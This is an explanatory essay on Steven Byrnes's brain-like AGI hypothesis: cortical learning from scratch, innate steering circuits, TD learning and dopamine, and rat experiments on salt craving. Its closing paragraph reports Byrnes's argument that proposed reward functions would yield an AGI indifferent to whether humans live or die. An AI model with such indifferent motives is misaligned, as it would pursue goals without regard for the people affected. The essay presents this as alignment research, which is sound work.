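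The similarity is only approximate. Parts of the cortex have three layers of cells and others six or more, and one widely used map distinguishes 180 areas. Byrnes treats these differences as different settings of one algorithm, partly because the three-layered tissue changes gradually into the six-layered kind. Even if he is right, the cortex might not start out useless, because two areas could run the same learning algorithm from different starting weights, some of them already useful. Engineers often do this when they start networks of one type with weights already suited to different tasks.

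Experiments on ferrets tested how far a brain area's job depends on its input. From the late 1980s, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT operated on newborn ferrets, whose brains are still very immature. They cut off the usual sound signals and removed some of the optic nerve's usual targets. Nerve fibers from the eye then grew into the pathway that leads to the auditory cortex, where cells came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

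In work published in 2000, the group rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they heard a sound and another when they saw a light, and showed the light only to the normal side. When they later showed the light to the rewired side, the ferrets mostly went to the light spout, so the animals seemed to be seeing with their auditory cortex.

This is strong evidence that input shapes what a cortical area does. But vision through the rewired cortex was less sharp than through normal visual cortex, and its map of angles was less orderly, so the areas were not fully interchangeable. Pinker, a psychologist who believes that much of the mind is innate, replied in *The Blank Slate* that sights and sounds require some of the same analysis, so similar innate circuits might serve both. The experiments can't rule that out, because the tissue might already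 have had some generally useful wiring before they began.

Another argument compares the size of the genome with the number of connections in the cortex. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can hold 2 bits. Galois gives the number of synapses in the cortex as 1.5 × 10^14. It takes about 33 bits to pick out one neuron among the cortex's ten billion or so, so a list of where each synapse leads would require far more information than the genome holds:

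Genome: 3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits

Cortex: 1.5 × 10^14 synapses × 33 bits ≈ 5 × 10^15 bits

The list would be about 800,000 times too long for the genome, even if the genome contained nothing else. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, reach a similar ratio with rounder numbers. They also point out that the genome of the worm *C. elegans* has ample room for a full table of the possible connections among its 302 neurons. The table takes about 90,000 bits, and the genome can hold about 200 million.

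Human genes can't list the connections of the cortex one by one, but they could contain compact rules that produce useful wiring, just as "connect to your four nearest neighbors" describes a grid of any size. Being unable to list every connection therefore limits how much information genes could build into the cortex before birth, but doesn't show that they build in none.

Byrnes also argues from randomness in the brain's wiring. In the cerebellum, the hippocampus and many areas of the cortex, tiny neurons called granule cells mix incoming signals in many combinations. He thinks chance decides which nearby inputs each cell connects to. Genetically identical fruit flies, for example, have different wiring in a similar structure. If the mixing is random, evolution can't fix in advance what any one of these cells will signal, so whatever receives the signals has to learn what they mean. The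 argument is persuasive for the fruit fly and fairly good for the cerebellum. A commenter with a neuroscience background disputed it for the cortex, where neighboring cells tend to respond to similar things and the next layer could have useful wiring even if the finer connections were random.

Byrnes's own confidence comes mostly from years of assuming the hypothesis is true, using it to explain facts about the brain and behavior, and repeatedly finding explanations that satisfy him. That is a good reason for him to continue, but it is weaker evidence for anyone else, since people can often find satisfying explanations that fit a theory they already hold.

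### The case for innate knowledge

Many researchers think the cortex begins with much more than a way to learn. Evolutionary psychologists such as Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that the mind consists largely of specialized modules that evolved to solve particular problems our ancestors faced. Cosmides and Tooby found that people who fail an abstract logic puzzle often solve it when it is about catching someone who takes a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. They concluded that humans evolved a mechanism for detecting cheaters.

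Some researchers, including Joshua Tenenbaum, who builds computer models of human thinking, argue that infants start with core knowledge, such as the expectation that hidden objects still exist. This would explain how children learn so much from so few examples.

Adults have had decades of practice at not being cheated, so the puzzle results are weak evidence about the cortex at birth. Infants are better evidence, but Byrnes notes that even a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn. He also distrusts some of the infant experiments. Two respected books report as fact that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, but researchers have disputed this for decades. Flashing lights and bursts of music also make newborns stick out their tongues.

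The neuroscientist Anthony Zador has a stronger case because he begins with animals that have hardly had time to learn. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he points out that a colt can walk within hours and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them. Zador concludes that most animal behavior comes from the genome, which contains compressed rules for wiring a brain. He calls this compression the "genomic bottleneck".

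Zador also explains why evolution would favor ability at birth. If two species are equally able as adults, one that performs at 98% of its adult level when born will outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, because more of its young survive the month. Learning is an advantage only if it eventually leads to better performance, or if the surroundings change too fast for evolution to keep up.

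Byrnes accepts that these behaviors are innate, but he thinks they come from outside the cortex. A foal could walk because the skill is built into its cortex, or because its brainstem and spinal cord contain reflexes that don't depend on the cortex. He complains that Zador discusses learning and innateness for the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex and brainstem might differ. *Complex computation from developmental priors* cites the mouse's reaction to a looming shape as behavior that seems built into the nervous system. Byrnes cites the same reaction to support his view, because a circuit in the mouse's brainstem detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run.

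Byrnes's reply works well for walking and fleeing. It also works for the monkeys if, as he believes, the brainstem directs a newborn's attention to faces and the cortex then learns about them. But Zador argues that some innate structure is in the cortex itself, where humans and other primates have a specialized area for faces. On this view, the area is an innate scaffold, and experience fills in the particular faces. Byrnes could accept the scaffold as part of the wiring plan, as long as it does nothing useful until experience has begun to fill it in.

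"Evolutionary pretraining" is the idea that evolution did for the cortex what a first round of training does for an artificial network. The cortex would still learn, but it would start from weights that were already useful. Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested whether a small genome could pass on so much ability. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to read handwritten digits. A second, much smaller network served as its genome and calculated how strongly to connect any two neurons, given their labels. The researchers alternated between training the large network on digits and training the small one to reproduce its weights.

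The large network, built from a genome 322 times smaller than itself, read 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 10% for random weights and about 98% after full training. With a genome more than a thousand times smaller, it still read 79% correctly. So compact rules can produce a network that works from the start. On a harder task, sorting color photographs into ten categories, a network built from a genome 92 times smaller scored 76%, compared with 89% after full training.

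However, the networks that began with a head start on the photographs then learned no faster than ordinary networks do from the same level. Results on new tasks were mixed. A genome made for digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognize clothing. But when the researchers used the photograph genome to set only the first layer or two of a network learning to read house numbers, it did better than a network with those layers copied directly from the trained one. To specify the whole cortex, the human genome would also have to compress it by a factor of several hundred thousand, hundreds of times more than in these experiments, although larger networks may compress better. The results show only that evolution could have pretrained a network like the cortex.

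### What would decide between the views

If Byrnes is right, silencing a newborn animal's cortex should leave nearly all of its innate behaviors intact, and silencing the relevant part of the brainstem should abolish them. Researchers could test both predictions. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who concluded that the human cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains that control slowly over the first year and beyond. The review supports his view on movement but is weaker evidence about perception, since a baby's cortex could already be analyzing what the baby sees without controlling what the baby does.

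The commenter with a neuroscience background pressed Byrnes hardest on perception. Cells in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids researchers have kept shut since birth. Byrnes asked whether this would happen without retinal waves, the bursts of activity that spread across the eye before it has seen anything. He thinks they may act as practice data. The commenter answered that blocking the waves badly disrupts the visual cortex, and that mice with abnormal waves fail to follow moving stripes.

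That result fits Byrnes's account, but we would also expect it if the cortex simply needs activity to grow properly. Byrnes allows for learning before birth, so he can attribute almost any ability in a newborn's cortex to practice in the womb, which makes his hypothesis hard to refute. A clearer test would remove the waves, keep the tissue healthy by some other means, and check whether the cortex still produced signals that helped the animal.

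Evidence from simpler animals could also help. If evolution pretrains an animal's learning systems, a single pathway could handle both innate and learned reactions to a smell, but Byrnes expects two separate pathways. *Two subsystems* mentions a 2010 study that found such a separation in *C. elegans*, though Byrnes is not an expert on worms and doesn't know whether the learning pathway learns from scratch.

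Experiments may never settle some of the disagreement. The commenter asked when a brain counts as "initialized", since it wires itself and learns at the same time. The genes could also put knowledge into a learning rule instead of the starting weights, and in an extreme case the rule's first step could set every weight to its adult value. Byrnes turned to engineering and asked whether code that did the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons, might look like an algorithm that learns from scratch. The commenter thought it might. They still believed that evolution gives the cortex a head start, but doubted that the head start was strictly necessary.

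This matters more for AGI than the dispute about newborns. If innate content in the cortex only saves time, programmers can leave it out and train for longer. If a learner can't reach general intelligence without it, they will have to discover what it is, and Byrnes's shortcut will take much longer. Zador leans toward the second view because he thinks innate wiring lets animals learn so quickly. Even so, he does not expect human-level intelligence to be especially hard to build once someone has built an AI that matches a mouse. Our ancestors developed language and reasoning in a very short time by evolutionary standards, and he sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's lacks.

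### Bodies, societies and chips

Another objection is that even a complete learning algorithm would not be intelligent by itself, because intelligence depends on having a body. Byrnes replies that programmers can give it one. That answers the claim that a machine can't be intelligent, but it doesn't settle how much harder the need for a body would make training. If a brain-like AGI had to learn from years of handling physical objects, training it with robots would be slow, and a simulation would have to be realistic enough to teach it the right things.

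A related objection is that people achieve things through trial and error and cooperation, and no isolated mind invented science. Byrnes agrees that cooperation is essential. But in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he points out that billions of humans developed language, science and a large economy over thousands of years, which billions of rocks would not have done, so something in each human brain makes the cooperation possible. If brain-like AGIs had the same ability, they could cooperate too, and he would count a society of them as an AGI.

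The hardware objection came from a commenter on the 2020 post, who argued that only "neuromorphic" chips, which signal in spikes as neurons do, could approach the brain's efficiency in power and space. Byrnes replied that an AGI doesn't have to be so efficient. He estimated that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much energy as a brain before its electricity cost more than the minimum wage where he lived. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so the computer would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $14 an hour at seven cents per kilowatt-hour.

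He also suggested that spikes might be a poor way to run the brain's algorithm, and that evolution used them only because it had nothing else. Electronic circuits can carry out a long series of steps much faster than neurons can. He put the chance that the first specialized chip for human-level AGI would use spikes at less than 10%, but admitted he had little basis for the number. The commenter agreed that the first such AGI would probably be software on ordinary computers, and expected neuromorphic chips to matter later, when AGIs had to be cheap or fit inside a robot. Neither could say how much computing the software would need, because that depends on an algorithm nobody has found.

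## The proposed design: a learner steered by innate rewards, 2022

Besides a learning algorithm for the cortex, a brain-like AGI would need motives and some way to turn what it learns into decisions. In his 2022 series, Byrnes proposed a design for the whole system, based on his account of motivation in humans and other mammals. He warns that this account represents his own beliefs, since neuroscientists have reached no consensus. Programmers could use the same layout with very different drives.

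### Two subsystems, each with its own senses

Byrnes hypothesizes that parts of the brain, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, learn from scratch, though this is disputed. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain fixed circuits that evolved for particular jobs.

*Two subsystems* compares these fixed circuits to what programmers call business logic, the code for specific rules such as which form to attach to a California tax return. Genes specify similar rules. When the body is cold, the circuits produce goosebumps. When it is undernourished, they produce hunger, start rewarding the cortex for finding food, and reduce fertility.

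Each subsystem processes sensory input separately. Signals from the eye go to the visual cortex, but also to the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that detects motion and threats. Neuroscientists agree that both pathways exist. The neuroscientist David Linden has called the duplication an example of clumsy evolution, but Byrnes would deliberately build it into an AGI. If the cortex learns from scratch, the genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will come to represent an approaching bird in any one mouse, so they can't connect those neurons to an escape reflex. The reflex therefore needs a fixed detector. An animal still has to learn things like the smell of one particular tree, because no fixed detector for them could have evolved.

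The Steering Subsystem sets the animal's goals but has no direct access to anything the animal has learned about the world, and most of the design follows from this problem.

Byrnes thinks the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of both the innate and the learning subsystems, and that the learning one later grew much more in some animals than in others. The telencephalon, which consists largely of the cortex and striatum, takes up 22% of a frog's brain, 45% of a crocodile's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's. His two-part split resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory of the 1960s, in which evolution stacked a thinking brain on top of a reptilian one, but he agrees that theory is wrong.

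### Value and prediction error

Byrnes thinks the two subsystems together carry out a form of actor-critic reinforcement learning. In the textbook version, an actor chooses what to do and a critic estimates how well things are likely to go. That estimate is the value of the current situation, meaning all the reward the system can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = expected total of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

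Here, s is the situation, r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each step of delay reduces a reward's worth.

A critic that had to wait for the whole future before correcting its estimate would learn very slowly. Temporal-difference (TD) learning makes a correction after every step, using the next estimate as a stand-in for the rest of the future. The size of the correction depends on the prediction error, δ (delta):

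δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In words, the error is the reward that has just arrived, plus the discounted value of the new situation s′, minus the value of the old one. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* explains the idea behind it: if value suddenly jumps, and something earlier could have predicted the jump, then the earlier situation was worth more than the critic had estimated. The critic therefore moves the old estimate by some fraction α (alpha) of the error:

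new V(s) = old V(s) + αδ

The actor learns from the same error. It becomes more likely to repeat an action that led to a positive error, and less likely to repeat one that led to a negative error.

Suppose a rat hears a bell at unpredictable times. A second later a hatch opens, and a second after that the rat gets food worth 10 units of reward. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let all values start at zero. On the first trial the only error comes with the food, and it raises the value of the open hatch to 5. On the second trial the error when the hatch opens is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, which raises the value of the bell to 2.25.

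| Trial | Error when the bell rings | Error when the hatch opens | Error when food arrives | Value of the bell afterwards | Value of the open hatch afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 4.05 | 3.38 | 1.25 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

The error moves from the food back to the bell. It stays there because nothing predicts the bell, so the moment before it rings keeps a value of about zero. If the hatch opened on a fifth trial and no food came, the error would be 0 − 9.38 = −9.38.

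### The dopamine evidence

Some dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain follow much the same pattern as the error columns in this table. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found the pattern in the 1990s. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* summarizes their finding that the neurons fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward, don't react to a reward that a signal has reliably predicted, and fire less than usual when an expected reward doesn't come. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* describes how, once a tone or light has repeatedly come before a sip of juice, the neurons respond more to the tone or light and less to the juice.

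Individual dopamine neurons often don't show the pattern seen in the group average. In recordings from rats, *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024) found a significant response to unexpected reward in 13 of 44 neurons and to missing reward in only 7, although the group as a whole shifted in the predicted directions.

Neuroscientists widely accept these recordings but still argue about what the signal means. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) calls the prediction-error account one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience but notes that it is controversial. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), a study of mice, poses a serious challenge to it. The amount the mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards, so over a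 fixed period they learned the same amount regardless of how many times the cue and reward were paired. A TD learner with a fixed α would learn more from more pairings. The researchers prefer a model in which learning works backward from a reward to its likely causes.

*Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) found that dopamine in one part of the striatum reflects an error based on only some of the information the animal is using. Byrnes's proposal doesn't depend on the exact textbook equation. His version already lets the brain change α from moment to moment, and even set it to zero when a distraction interrupts a train of thought. But it does require dopamine, or something closely related, to carry corrections to earlier predictions, so a learning rule that works purely backward would be a bigger problem.

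### From one prediction to hundreds

The textbook critic predicts only reward, but Byrnes thinks the brain makes the same kind of prediction about many other things, such as whether the animal is about to salivate, shiver or run. He builds up to this in *The "short-term predictor"*, the fourth post of his series.

A short-term predictor anticipates a signal by a fraction of a second. For example, someone who often gets hit in the face just after hearing a golfer shout "Fore!" will start to flinch at the shout. The predictor receives many context signals, including sounds and the person's knowledge that this is a golf course, as well as a supervisor signal from the blow itself. It strengthens its connections from any context neurons that tend to fire about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor does, and its output then triggers the flinch before the blow lands.

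This is supervised learning, in which the correction specifies what the output should have been. A reward gives only a score, so a system that learns from rewards has to find improvements by trial and error. Byrnes expects evolution to have used supervised learning wherever a suitable correction was available. He guesses that the cerebellum alone contains about 300,000 short-term predictors, which make up for slow nerves by sending signals slightly early.

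Byrnes adds a loop so that the predictor can predict further ahead. The predictor's output goes to a fixed circuit in the Steering Subsystem, which sends back the supervisor signal. If the circuit has no information of its own, it sends the prediction back unchanged, which Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode". If it does have information, it sends back its own value, which he calls an override.

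The release of digestive enzymes before a meal is one example. While a person is on the bus to a restaurant, their brainstem has no evidence that food is coming, so the prediction alone determines how much enzyme the body makes. The circuit overrides the prediction to raise production if the person starts eating without enough enzymes, or to stop it if it has continued for a long time and no food has arrived. Each override corrects the predictor, which eventually learns to output the value that the next override will set, even if that override is many minutes away.

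The predictor for reward works the same way, and its target is slightly different from the textbook one:

Textbook target for V(s): r + γV(s′)

Byrnes's target for V(s): the circuit's own value if it has one, and otherwise V(s′)

The textbook rule adds up rewards over time, while in Byrnes's version a new reward replaces the prediction. He argues that his version fits people better, because a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for twenty. Apart from discounting, the two rules agree when a single reward comes at the end, as in a game of Go. He suspects the right rule is somewhere between the two and doesn't think the choice matters much.

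A well-known weakness of textbook TD learning is that value moves back only one step per attempt, as it did from the food to the hatch and then to the bell. At 0.3 seconds a step, a person would need nearly nine million vacations to learn to plan one a month ahead. Byrnes answers that some concepts stay active the whole time. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is in a person's mind on the bus and is still there at the first bite, so a single lunch can be enough to connect that thought with food.

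Byrnes also finds a possible example of an override in a story by the psychiatrist David Burns. As a teenager, Burns was afraid of heights, and a teacher had him stand at the top of a ladder until the fear went away, which it did suddenly and for good after about 15 minutes. On Byrnes's account, the fear predictor kept giving the same output because nothing around Burns was changing. Eventually a brainstem circuit overrode the pointless alarm, which retrained the predictor. The story fits the model well, but it is one anecdote, and the model is a sketch that Byrnes has run through in his head but never simulated.

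There is better evidence that dopamine can teach more than one thing. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) identified a dopamine signal at the tail end of the striatum in mice that strengthens whatever action the animal usually takes after a sound, regardless of reward. Flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the fly's learning center, according to an essay by the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone in the magazine Asterisk. Both findings make a single all-purpose teaching signal less likely, though neither shows that mammals have separate predictors for goosebumps and tears.

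### How a thought becomes a plan

Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors, because in his full model their context is whatever the animal is thinking. He expects a human brain to have hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and nearby areas such as part of the amygdala. The most important one predicts valence, his word for the brain's overall judgment of whether the current thought is worth continuing. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), he estimates that the valence predictor takes up perhaps 20% of a rodent's striatum and related areas, while each of the others takes up a tiny fraction of one percent.

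Thoughts come from the Thought Generator, which is roughly the cortex. It contains the world-model, a huge web of patterns that the animal has learned mostly by predicting what it will see, hear and feel next. A "thought" here includes everything the cortex is representing at a given moment, such as a sound, a memory or an intention to stand up. The world-model limits what an animal can think, so a person sitting at a desk can imagine scuba diving but can't sincerely believe it is happening.

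The brain then repeats one cycle. The cortex produces a thought, and each Thought Assessor turns it into a single number. Byrnes calls the full set of numbers a scorecard. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with what it detects for itself, such as pain or an empty stomach. It triggers hormones and reflexes, sends corrections to the Thought Assessors, and issues the actual valence. If the valence is high, the thought stays and can drive the muscles, but if it is low enough, the thought disappears and the cortex produces another.

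Suppose that after its fourth trial, the rat from the earlier example discovers that a path on the left leads to a pedal that rings the bell. It thinks of staying where it is, and the valence predictor outputs 0. Then it thinks of going left. Its world-model connects the path to the bell, and the bell is already worth 6.19, so the predictor outputs 0.9 × 6.19, or 5.57. The Steering Subsystem has no information to the contrary and returns 5.57 as the actual valence. The rat goes left, although it has never been rewarded for going left.

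If the rat feels sick, thinking about the pedal still produces a valence guess of 5.57, but another Thought Assessor predicts that the rat is about to eat. A fixed circuit combines this prediction with the signs of nausea and overrides the guess with, say, −3, so the rat drops the plan. The valence predictor also gets an error of −3 − 5.57 = −8.57. Since nausea is part of its context, it will probably give a lower guess the next time the rat feels sick.

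There is some direct evidence that rats consider options one after another. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded activity in the hippocampus of rats that had paused at a fork in a maze. The activity represented places ahead of the rat, first along one path and then along the other, as if the rat were imagining each in turn.

One reader of the series objected that this account doesn't explain why people don't just daydream. Vividly imagining a slice of cake should activate the idea of eating cake much more strongly than looking up the nearest cash machine does, even though only the trip to the cash machine leads to any cake. Byrnes replied that the cortex must contain some signal that separates real plans from fantasies, since people can tell them apart, and that the valence predictor would learn early in life to use it. His reply is reasonable, but he doesn't know what the signal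 is, and an engineer would have to build it.

### What the rats did

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes the experiment that best illustrates an override. Whenever a certain metal lever came out of the wall, rats got a squirt of salt solution in the mouth, about three times as salty as seawater. They quickly learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least fifty pairings of the lever with the salt, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that make the body react as if it badly needs salt, a state none of the rats had been in before.

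The next day the lever came out again, with no salt. The rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it the first time it appeared, before they could have learned that salt now tasted good. Their behavior toward a lever that signaled sugar stayed the same, and they still ignored one that signaled nothing. When their salt levels returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal.

A critic that relied only on past rewards would still have given the lever a low value. Robinson and Berridge concluded that the brain recalculates desire on the spot by combining what a cue predicts with the body's current state. In Byrnes's terms, the valence guess was still negative, but another Thought Assessor was predicting salt, and an innate circuit combined that prediction with the body's need for salt to produce a positive valence. Recordings in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for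 sodium* support part of this, showing that rats' dopamine neurons fired less than usual at a salty taste under normal conditions, but after salt depletion fired even more than they had for sugar.

Other experiments seem to contradict this one. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Later they tested the same rats when thirsty but not hungry, with both devices disconnected. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, but the others did not favor it. So rats seem to know without experience that salt is good when they lack it, but not that sugar water is good when they are thirsty.

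Byrnes suggests that the difference lies in timing. The salt arrived the moment the lever went back into the wall, while the sugar water required a press and then a walk to a flap. He proposes that predictions of bodily reactions extend only a few seconds ahead, and that only the valence guess extends further. An accidental result from Balleine's work supports this. Rats that had learned the task while hungry still pressed the food lever often when full, but they seldom opened the flap to get the food.

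An older experiment, which Dickinson and a colleague published in 1983, is harder to explain. Rats that needed salt pressed a lever more often than other rats, but it made no difference whether the lever had delivered salt water or plain water. Byrnes suggests that being in the cage was enough to make the rats expect salt, and that the resulting positive valence encouraged whatever they happened to think of doing, such as the obvious action of pressing the lever.

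A model this flexible could explain many different results, as Byrnes largely concedes. He is unsure even of his interpretation of the salt experiment, because the rats might have been slightly short of salt earlier in their lives, and their valence predictors might have generalized from that. In January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified the timing, since people can feel their stomach turn just thinking about a food that once made them sick. He considers experiments like these an indirect way to learn about the brain, and gives more weight to studies that trace connections between neurons or that stimulate or destroy neurons.

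### How a fixed circuit could reward friendship

Salt is an easy case because the brainstem can detect its taste. Friendship is harder because it has no comparable sensory signal, and no gene can specify which cortical neurons will represent a particular friend. In the Asterisk essay, Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed when he makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The Steering Subsystem produces the shame, but it has no representation of "scientist".

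Byrnes proposes that the Steering Subsystem can reward thoughts about friendship even though the genes don't specify which neurons will represent it. Suppose an infant has innate circuits that calm the body in response to a smiling face or a gentle touch, and that this calm is rewarding. One Thought Assessor learns to predict the calming response, at first mainly from sights and sounds. Over the years, the child's cortex develops a concept of a certain playmate, and later of friendship in general. Neurons involved in these concepts are often active just before the calming response, so the Thought Assessor strengthens its connections from them. Eventually a letter from the friend is enough to trigger the prediction. The prediction reaches the Steering Subsystem along a connection whose meaning the genes have fixed, and a simple rule there can reward it.

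This example is simplified. Byrnes has a more detailed theory of social drives, which he has worked out furthest for laughter. He thinks a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as in tickling or a play fight. With experience, the predictions that feed this circuit come to include much more abstract threats, so adults also laugh at jokes and awkward moments.

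Similar proposals predate Byrnes's series. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman built a computer model of how infants might learn to recognize hands. It starts with a simple detector for events in which one object sets another moving, and labels whatever caused the motion as a hand. Since people usually look at what their hands are doing, the model can then use hands to learn to tell which way a person is looking. Their work makes it plausible that crude innate signals could lead a learner to fairly abstract concepts.

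Songbirds provide evidence that reward in the brain can depend on something learned. A young bird memorizes an older tutor's song and then practices it. Its dopamine neurons respond according to how close each note comes to the memorized one. This error signal is suppressed when the bird sings to a potential mate. The bird's genes can't contain the tutor's exact song, so an innate drive to copy it must use a learned memory.

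### Why the hypothalamus and brainstem

Byrnes claims that all human motives start in the Steering Subsystem, including the ones people are proudest of. If someone goes on a hunger strike for freedom, he thinks the desire for freedom comes from an innate drive, just as hunger does. He argues that reason alone can't explain why the striker cares about freedom and not about something pointless, because any chain of reasons has to end in something that simply feels good or bad. He disagrees here with Jeff Hawkins, a brain theorist whose division of the brain influenced him but who places our higher aims in the cortex.

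*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* supports this with the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. A cortex that learned only to predict its sensory input would know a great deal but have no goals. Similarly, RL programs pursue nothing in particular when their reward is always zero. If these arguments are right, motives need an innate source, but it could be anywhere in the brain.

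The evidence for the role of the hypothalamus and brainstem comes mostly from rodents. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control aggression and others that control parenting. Marblestone cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified hypothalamic circuits in mice that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animals to seek company afterwards. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different group of hypothalamic neurons that controls mating by combining the animal's internal drive with social contact.

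One reader doubted that circuits this simple could do so much, giving the example of a newborn opossum, which climbs into its mother's pouch and finds a free teat after less than two weeks in the womb. Byrnes replied by citing a 1982 study in which infant rats appeared to suckle normally after their cortex was removed. He acknowledged that the operation had removed only some of the Learning Subsystem.

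Neuroscientists broadly accept that the hypothalamus helps control hunger, mating, aggression and parental care. Byrnes expects the same kind of circuit to underlie the human sense of justice, but this is much more speculative, and nobody has found such a circuit.

### Marblestone's many cost functions

Marblestone came to a similar view by another route. In 2016 he proposed that evolution had given the brain many specific cost functions, each of which might train a different part of the cortex. A cost function measures how badly a learning system is doing, so it works like a reward function with the sign reversed. He argues in Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have paid little attention to what they train their systems to learn, and he thinks they can still learn something about this from neuroscience.

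Marblestone's proposal differs from Byrnes's in emphasis. Its cost functions would train different areas of cortex to do different things. In Byrnes's proposal, the cortex learns its world-model mainly by predicting sensory input, and most of the evolved variety is in the signals that train the Thought Assessors. These signals still feed into one valence, because an animal choosing between eating and resting needs a common scale. Marblestone now largely endorses Byrnes's account, but he also commented on drafts of the series, so his support isn't fully independent.

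As evidence, Marblestone cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues on the cell types of the mouse brain. A disproportionate number of the distinct types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if those regions contain many special-purpose circuits while the cortex repeats a more general one. But a count of cell types doesn't show what the circuits compute. Cortical cells of a few types could still have useful connections from birth, and some of the variety in the other regions probably serves functions unrelated to teaching the cortex, such as breathing.

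Other neuroscientists argue for fewer objectives. According to Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026), Amitai Shenhav, who studies decision-making, argued at a seminar that the brain most likely has only one objective function and may not represent goals explicitly. He also suggested that RL is "probably over" as an explanation, because models that work for simple laboratory tasks fail on tasks like driving while talking to a child in the back seat. Byrnes could agree about the single objective, since valence plays that role in his design, but not about abandoning RL.

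### How the design differs from MuZero

The game-playing program MuZero is one of the existing systems most similar to this design. It has a learned model, a critic that estimates value and an actor that suggests moves, and it uses all three to search through possible continuations before each move. Byrnes compares the brain to systems like MuZero, but the differences are large.

In a brain, the reward depends partly on what the animal is thinking, because the Steering Subsystem takes the Thought Assessors' predictions as inputs. A person lying alone in bed can remember something funny, laugh, and enjoy it, although nothing in the room has changed. Textbook RL usually assumes that reward depends only on the state of the world and the action taken. MuZero, for example, gets its rewards from the game.

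The world-models also learn differently. MuZero's model has to capture only what helps it predict rewards, values and good moves, while the cortex in Byrnes's account learns to predict the senses in general. MuZero plans one move at a time, but a person can jump from "I'll visit my sister in May" to what to bring. MuZero also stops learning when its makers stop training it, while a brain keeps learning.

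Byrnes admits that the brain might not count as model-based RL by a strict textbook definition. He uses the term in a minimal sense, in which a child who has touched a hot stove comes to think of touching it as bad and uses a model of the world to avoid doing it again. Few neuroscientists would deny that the brain does this, but a definition this minimal also gives little guidance on how to build such a system.

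### What programmers would have to supply

The largest missing part is the cortex's learning algorithm. The series describes what the Thought Generator does but not the procedure it follows. Byrnes would rather nobody worked out those details until safety research is further along. His account of brain anatomy is also provisional. He has redrawn the diagrams several times, and in 2024 he deleted much of his original discussion because he had decided it was wrong.

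The Steering Subsystem of an AGI could be far simpler than a human's. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes suggests that it would need a curiosity drive, at least early in training. RL programs did badly at the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, until researchers rewarded them for exploring. An AGI that already knew a lot might no longer need the drive, since it would have learned that finding things out is useful.

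A learner driven only by curiosity might never learn anything useful, because it could study the shapes of clouds forever. Byrnes therefore expects programmers to add a drive to pay attention to people and language. Newborn humans seem to have a similar drive in the brainstem, which draws their attention to faces and speech. The artificial version would only need a program that detects speech, which is easy to make. Neither curiosity nor this drive would give the AGI any reason to care about the people it was listening to.

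## Why such a system could have dangerous motives, 2022 to 2026

A brain-like AGI's motives would depend heavily on what programmers put in its reward function. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), Byrnes argues that every reward function people have suggested to him would produce an AGI that doesn't care whether humans live or die. Researchers use "alignment" to mean giving an AI the motives its designers intend.

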